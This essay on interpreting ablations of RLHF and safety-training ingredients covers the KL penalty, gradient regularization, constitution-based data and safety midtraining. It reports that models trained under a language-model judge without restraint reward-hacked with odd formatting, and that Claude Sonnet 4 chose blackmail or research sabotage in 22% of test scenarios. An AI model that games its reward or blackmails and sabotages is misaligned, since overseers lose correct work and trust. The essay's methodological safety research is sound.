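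Grouping ingredients by suspected function saves far more. Chen and colleagues show that if a score is the sum of separate parts, each depending on its own group of ingredients, a researcher can calculate the Shapley values within each group and ignore the others. If ten ingredients fall into groups of four, three and three, testing every combination within one group at a time, with the other groups left complete, takes 30 recipes instead of 1,024. The researcher can then check whether the groups are separate with four more recipes that leave out two or all three of them. At the same price per model, the 34 recipes would cost about $1.2 million.

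A researcher with less money can remove whole groups of ingredients first. With three groups, this takes four runs, including one with the full recipe, and only groups whose removal causes a loss need further testing.

The groups should reflect what the ingredients do, not when they act. Safety examples in SFT and safety examples in DPO belong together because either might make up for the loss of the other. Less obvious backups, such as a system prompt that prevents the same failures as a dataset, can end up in the wrong group. The four additional recipes might reveal such a mistake, since removing both groups would then do more damage than expected from removing each one separately.

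### Whether redundancy can excuse any null result

A sceptic might object that someone could use redundancy to defend the importance of any ingredient against any evidence. If removing a dataset changes nothing, its defenders can claim that another ingredient produced the same benefit. If removing both changes nothing, they can point to a third.

A claim of redundancy is easy to test if it names the backup ingredient and predicts that removing both ingredients will do more harm than the single removals suggest. Without those details, the claim is hard to test. A researcher might predict, for example, that removing the safety conversations and the preference round together will raise the misalignment rate by at least 10 points. If the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below 10 points, the prediction has failed. Stating the figure in advance stops anyone from treating a 1-point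 rise as a success.

Suggesting a third backup after a failed prediction is sometimes reasonable, since the yeast experiments found many effects that appeared only when three genes were missing. But this is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. The defenders also cannot keep suggesting backups forever, because a recipe has a limited number of ingredients and the last possible test is to remove them all.

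That last test can settle the matter at once. Suppose that no ingredient ever lowers the score. Then for any recipe $S$,

$$v(\varnothing)\leq v(S)\leq v(N)$$

Suppose no ingredient lowers the score. If the bare recipe then scores as well as the full one, every recipe in between must have the same score, and all the ingredients are idle on that test. Precise measurements of those two recipes are therefore enough to rule out any redundancy among the ingredients. If an ingredient could lower the score, the two recipes might match only because a helpful ingredient and a harmful one cancel out.

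In the study by Yu and colleagues, the model scored 73.3% both with all four instructions and with none, so the instructions had no combined effect on the score that they could have produced redundantly. Someone could still argue that the model's training was the backup, because a model that has learned to check its work may not need an instruction to do so. The experiment couldn't test this because it used the same model throughout. If that argument is right, the instructions should improve the answers of a model without that training.

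## Reading published ablations of RLHF ingredients

Published ablations seldom remove several ingredients together, so they can miss cases where one ingredient makes up for the loss of another. A reader can still narrow down the explanations by checking what stayed in the recipe when an ingredient was removed, since anything that stayed could have produced the same effect.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

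During RL, the KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. Several developers dropped it in 2025. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics without the penalty. The paper argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model learning to reason at length has to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary.

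*DAPO* supports this with reasoning rather than an ablation. Its results table starts from a baseline that scores 30 on a mathematics competition, then adds five techniques one at a time to reach 50. No row isolates the penalty. The order also affects how much each listed technique adds. Dynamic sampling, which skips problems the model always or never solves, was added last, so its 8 points are a leave-one-out effect. The 1 point from changing the loss function was measured before dynamic sampling was added.

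Two other features of the recipe limited what could go wrong. A program compared each final answer with the known solution and scored it 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. This left far less to exploit than a learned reward model would have. The recipe also kept clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or lower it by more than 20%, before the model generates a new batch of answers.

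Clipping only partly replaces the KL penalty because its reference point moves with the model. It limits only the latest step, while the penalty applies to the whole distance from the starting model. With clipping alone, a token that became 28% more likely in each of ten rounds would end up about 12 times as likely as it was at the start. *DAPO* shows at most that RL can work without the penalty on problems with checkable answers. It does not estimate how much the penalty would have helped or hurt.

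Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on smaller models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. In one, a program checked the answer and its format. In the other, the correctness check was replaced by a small language model that saw the right answer and graded each attempt from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 37.5% of the problems before training.

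| Source of the reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Removing the KL penalty raised accuracy by half a point with the program and lowered it by 53.6 points with the judge. Models trained without a restraint learned to get high grades with odd formatting instead of correct answers.

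These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 53.6 points. The pattern was different in a smaller model trained with three seeds. With the program, removing the penalty raised accuracy from 44.2% to 52.1%, so the penalty was hurting accuracy. With the judge, removing it lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 20.7%, a drop within the variation between seeds.

### Substitution and a change of task

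The program and the KL penalty prevent the collapse in different ways, although they look like backups for each other in the table above, where the model fails only when both are missing. The penalty restrains a model that could gain by exploiting its reward, while the program leaves the model little to exploit. When the developers of mathematics models dropped the penalty, nothing took over its role, because most of the need for it had already gone.

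The difference matters when the developer moves to another task. A true substitute is part of the recipe and keeps working, but a checkable answer is a property of the task, and no program can check whether a reply to a grieving user was kind. A developer who concluded from results on mathematics that the penalty was useless, and then trained on human preferences without it, would have neither the penalty nor the checkable answers that had seemed to replace it.

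Gradient regularization is a better candidate for a substitute, because it prevented the collapse while the same judge was still giving the grades. It adds a penalty on the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward $J$ changes as the model's weights $\phi$ change:

$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\rVert^{2}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that an exploit often depends on exact details, so a slight change to the answer sharply lowers the score. Penalizing steep gradients steers training away from these narrow peaks in the reward without tying the model to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could fail if a reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region.

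Gradient regularization was also tested on ordinary RLHF, with a learned reward model and no checkable answers. Removing the KL penalty lowered the preference win rate by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points in models of three sizes. Gradient regularization alone beat the KL penalty by 1.6, 1.6 and 6.4 points. A developer who uses gradient regularization can therefore probably drop the KL penalty, but no run combined the two, so the penalty might still add something.

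Those losses of 4 to 9 points probably understate the value of limiting over-optimization. The researchers used early stopping in every run, choosing when to end training by watching the win rate. Early stopping limits the damage from over-optimization, as the penalty does, and it stayed in place when they removed the penalty. The losses are therefore estimates of the effect of removing the penalty while early stopping is still in use.

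### A moving reference and a corrected reward

The KL penalty has two parts that a developer can change separately, its weight $\beta$ and the reference model from which it measures distance. Most ablations vary only the weight. A reference reset keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current model. On paper, this amounts to weakening the penalty. For a reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective satisfies

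$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If $\pi_1$ becomes the new reference and training reaches its optimum again, the answer's probability picks up the same exponential factor a second time. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is also the optimum of a single run with weight $\beta/k$.

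When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, resets worked better than any of the range of fixed weights they tried. Resets raised the model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute the gain to the path that training takes, because a long run after the reward has levelled off tends to settle where the reward model is more accurate. One of the four models they tested did not improve, scoring 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them. Still, a researcher who finds that no value of $\beta$ helps much has tested only one version of the ingredient.

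Correcting the reward is another way to do without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) adds a bonus that hedges against errors in the reward model. The bonus favours answers that score well but that the model still rarely gives, because neglecting them would lose the most reward if the scores were slightly wrong. A stronger reward model, standing in for people's true preferences, gave the method a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard algorithm.

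Two restraints remain in that comparison. The first is early stopping with perfect information, since a peak score is the result of stopping training at the best moment. The second is KL divergence, which Wang and colleagues still use to set the size of the correction. They removed the penalty from the objective, but distance from the starting model still influences training.

### The rewriting step in "Teaching Claude Why"

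In the KL case, the removal looked harmless because something else had changed. A large effect can be misleading too. In an example from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that offer a harmful way to reach a goal, such as blackmail or sabotaging research. The model took the harmful option in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face lowered the rate to about 1%.

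To generate these conversations, Claude drafted scenarios from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and then revised the users' messages. It wrote a first response under a system prompt that encouraged answers consistent with the constitution. It then reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response.

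The misalignment rate was 2% when the users' messages weren't revised, which is within the margin of error, and 19% when the responses weren't rewritten. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that rewriting the responses accounts for a 19-fold reduction.

The 19-fold figure is a leave-one-out effect expressed as a ratio. The full dataset improves on the original model by 21 percentage points, but by only 3 without the rewriting step, which is strong evidence that the step was important in this pipeline. The ratio is fragile because its denominator is close to zero. If the true rate with the full pipeline were 0.5%, the reduction would be 38-fold, and if it were 1.5%, about 13-fold.

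The figure does not measure each step's share of the reduction. Rewriting needs a scenario, a draft and a constitution, so removing any of those might lose just as much of the reduction. The same applies to a reward model and the RL stage that uses it. We could credit the whole reduction to rewriting only if it worked equally well without the other steps, which makes little sense because it edits what they produce.

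When the researchers removed the rewriting but kept the system prompt, the misalignment rate rose to 19%, so the system prompt could not replace the rewriting. The result doesn't show whether the rewriting could replace the system prompt. Both push the response towards the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could merge the two steps. On a different dataset, the best such system prompt lowered the misalignment rate from 15% to about 3%. A developer who removed the system prompt from the advice pipeline and saw no change might conclude that it never helps, when in fact the later rewriting had made it unnecessary in that pipeline.

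The result for revising users' messages could have a similar explanation, because whoever rewrites the response can make up for a weak question. Removing both steps would reveal little here, because removing the rewriting alone already brings the rate to 19%, close to the original model's 22%. Any effect of the revision step would be easier to detect on a harder test, where the full dataset still leaves a substantial failure rate.

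### Ingredients that match on one measure

Kutasov and colleagues also compared the advice data with a more obvious ingredient, transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in the test. Reducing the misalignment rate to about 1% took about 85 million tokens of these transcripts, compared with 3 million tokens of the advice data.

On this measure, the two datasets look interchangeable. If a recipe contained both, dropping either would probably leave the rate near 1%, although the researchers don't report training a model on both. But the model trained on advice did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The transcripts closely resembled the test, and training on data similar to a test can lower the measured rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. A developer who kept only the transcripts because the two datasets tied on the test would have chosen the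 one that did worse on the audit.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two interventions together as well as separately. Both inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Some models were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, some only in its final phase, and some in both. All had the same post-training.

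Removing the early reflections from the model with both kinds weakened its grasp of the written values, and it made more misaligned choices in moral dilemmas it had not trained on. Its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards did not weaken. Removing the late reflections lowered that resistance but left the values largely intact. Each ingredient is important on one measure and dispensable on another, so a table with a single score would make one of them look unnecessary.

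The measured benefit grew with the size of the experiment. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, early reflections lowered the rate of misaligned choices by about 2 points compared with ordinary pretraining. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the reduction was 18 points. The benefit also depended on post-training data written in the same style as the reflections. A developer who ran the ablation on the smaller model, or with different post-training, could easily have concluded that the reflections did nothing.

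Parts of a single dataset can also substitute for one another. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes an experiment that replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's RL data with conversations that reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat one trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 evaluations. When the researchers left all health and science conversations out of the 5%, the model still improved on health evaluations. When they used only health conversations, it improved on tests of deception outside health.

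Removing one subject at a time would therefore probably make every subject look dispensable, even though the conversations as a whole had a clear effect. The evidence is indirect, because Jagadeesh and colleagues compared these narrower mixtures with the baseline, while measuring a leave-one-out effect requires comparing them with the full mixture.

### Safety training in more than one stage

Kutasov and colleagues report that their methods work at several stages and that the benefits stack. Training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To test whether such gains survive RL, they gave the same harmlessness RL to four versions of a smaller model that had been trained differently beforehand. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitutional documents first, and then one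 got generic fine-tuning, one got high-quality harmlessness data, and one got conversations about Claude's values.

The documents' advantage persisted through RL, and the researchers describe the interaction as positive. This is good evidence that the documents help when fine-tuning is generic. But the set has no model with high-quality fine-tuning and no documents, so we can't calculate the documents' leave-one-out effect in the better recipe. That effect could be much smaller, because the advice data alone brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to about 1% on the related tests, which would leave the documents almost nothing to improve there.

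*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all four combinations of a similar pair of ingredients. The first ingredient is training on worked reasoning about both harmful and ordinary requests before post-training. The second is safety prompts in RL, which used either a mixture of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone, with 5,000 prompts in total each time. The table is calculated from the differences reported for a 4-billion-parameter model. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that succeed.

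| Recipe | Safety score compared with the full recipe |
|---|---|
| Safety midtraining and safety data in RL | – |
| Safety midtraining, general RL | −1.4 points |
| No safety midtraining, safety data in RL | −5.9 points |
| No safety midtraining, general RL | −19.1 points |

An ordinary ablation would include only the first three rows. In those rows, removing the safety data in RL worsens the result by 1.4 points and removing midtraining worsens it by 5.9, a total of 7.3. Removing both together worsens it by 19.1. Without midtraining, the safety data in RL has an effect of 13.2 points, more than nine times its leave-one-out effect. This is the masking that the earlier arithmetic predicts. Both ingredients are ordinary choices in a recipe, and the researchers replaced the missing safety prompts instead of just deleting them.

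The pattern is less consistent for supervised fine-tuning. If midtraining and later safety data are substitutes, midtraining should matter more when the fine-tuning data contain no safety examples. Without those examples, its effect rose from 8.3 to 15.1 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 5.3 to 6.0 in the 4-billion model, and it fell from 9.2 to 6.5 in the 8-billion model. These comparisons use models fine-tuned on answers they generated themselves. When the baselines were instead fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers, the effect rose at all three sizes, but that comparison also changes which model generated the answers.

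Zhao and colleagues found that the stage can matter as much as the data. When they used their reasoning examples for fine-tuning, 22.8% of harmful requests succeeded, the same rate as with standard fine-tuning data, but the rate was 7.5% when they used the examples for midtraining. An ablation at the fine-tuning stage would have made the examples look useless. The result of removing a dataset from one stage may not hold at other stages, so a paper that reports such an ablation should specify the stage.

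### Effects that appear only after later training

Some safety training looks redundant when a model is finished but helps once someone trains the model further. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a brief judgment of whether the passage was safe after about every hundred words of pretraining text. They added similar judgments to the fine-tuning data so that the model would learn to check its own answers as it wrote them.

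Li and colleagues' model and two others without the verdicts all had near-zero failure rates on plain harmful requests, so that test could not distinguish the methods. Their results differed clearly under harder attempts to get around the safeguards. Li and colleagues then isolated the pretraining ingredient by removing the verdicts from pretraining and keeping them in fine-tuning. The resulting model recognised 80% of unsafe responses, compared with 91% for the full recipe.

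Both versions of the model stayed safe after further fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model that had learned the habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the other kept it far better. The verdicts in post-training could therefore replace those in pretraining when later fine-tuning was harmless, but not when it was harmful. A developer who never tested the model after further training would have had little reason to include the pretraining stage.

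That robustness also relied on two aids. Li and colleagues mixed a few of the original fine-tuning examples into the new data, and they added a cue that prompted the model to begin its check. Nobody can enforce these aids once a model's weights are public. When the researchers removed both, the unsafe rate rose from 0% to about 21% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to about 80% after harmful fine-tuning. They removed the two together, so we can't tell from this result whether one would have been enough.

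Baines and colleagues give reasons to doubt that early training is a dependable backup. In their shipping experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Models learned those five equally well with or without midtraining on the charter. On the two rules that the examples left out, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

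The null result on the five rules means that fine-tuning was enough to teach them. Midtraining still had an effect, as the other two rules show. But 53% is far from reliable, and the gain shrank when the midtraining documents only described the two rules instead of demonstrating them. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on.

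The effect of midtraining also depended on the type of later training. When the later examples fitted both the charter and the profit motive, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after RL without visible reasoning. Together with the earlier result that a 2% share of contrary examples could undo most of the effect, this suggests that midtraining has the most influence when later training is ambiguous, and is unnecessary when later training provides clear demonstrations.

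These results seem to conflict with the persistence that Kutasov and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found, but the later training differed in each case. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, and the general RL in *Safety Mid-Training* gave the model little reason to become less safe, whereas the contrary shipping examples trained the model toward the opposite of the charter. Baines and colleagues ran most recipes only once and deliberately used an artificial task, so their percentages may not carry over to real products. An early ingredient's measured value depends on what comes after it, and this general lesson is better supported than the percentages because it rests on several experiments.

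### Questions to put to an ablation table

A reader can apply the following questions to any table of removals. Each comes from a case in which the answer changed the conclusion.

| Question | Case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Does the table contain the removal at all? | *DAPO* left out the KL penalty but had no row for it |
| Did the task or the reward make the ingredient unnecessary? | Removing the penalty was harmless with a program and ruinous with a judge |
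| Which other safeguards stayed in every row? | Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping with and without the penalty |
| Did the researchers test more than one version of the ingredient? | No fixed penalty weight matched a reference that moved |
| Is the score already close to its limit? | Dropping the revision of users' messages moved the rate from about 1% to 2% |
| Is the effect a ratio with a tiny denominator? | The 19-fold reduction came from dividing by about 1% |
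| Do other measures agree? | Early and late reflections each looked dispensable on a different test |
| Which combination is missing? | Anthropic's set had no model with high-quality fine-tuning and no constitutional documents |
| Would a larger model or more data change the result? | A 2-point effect grew to 18 points in Minder and colleagues |
| What happens after further training? | Verdicts in pretraining mattered most after harmful fine-tuning |

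Few papers will answer all ten questions well. If a paper never removes two ingredients together, that gap is most serious when both plainly aim at the same behaviour. If the researchers retuned the recipe after removing an ingredient, it also matters whether they tuned the full recipe as carefully.

### Null results and explanations of why RLHF worked

A null result can refute the claim that an ingredient is necessary. The mathematics recipes of 2025 worked without a KL penalty, which refutes the claim that RL on language models always needs one. But they provide little evidence about why the penalty was useful in earlier RLHF, which optimized a learned reward model, because the comparison by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that the penalty's value depends heavily on how easily the model can exploit the reward.

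The same problem arises whenever someone ablates a recent recipe to explain an older one. In the RL experiment by Zhao and colleagues, safety data mattered far less after safety midtraining. Someone who studied only recipes with that midtraining would conclude that safety data in RL had never mattered much, when in fact a newer ingredient now provided most of the same benefit.

A series of null results also doesn't show that good behaviour came from somewhere else, such as the base model. In the same experiment, the two removal effects leave 11.8 of the 19.1 points unaccounted for, yet all of those points come from the two ingredients the researchers removed.

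RLHF needs some way to keep a model from exploiting errors in its reward, and the evidence on the KL penalty supports the view that several ingredients can do this. A penalty on distance from the reference model can work, as can a penalty on steep gradients or a correction to the reward. Stopping training early limits the damage, and a reward with few errors leaves little to exploit. If this view is right, removing any one safeguard will often look harmless, but performance will fall sharply when a learned reward is left with none.
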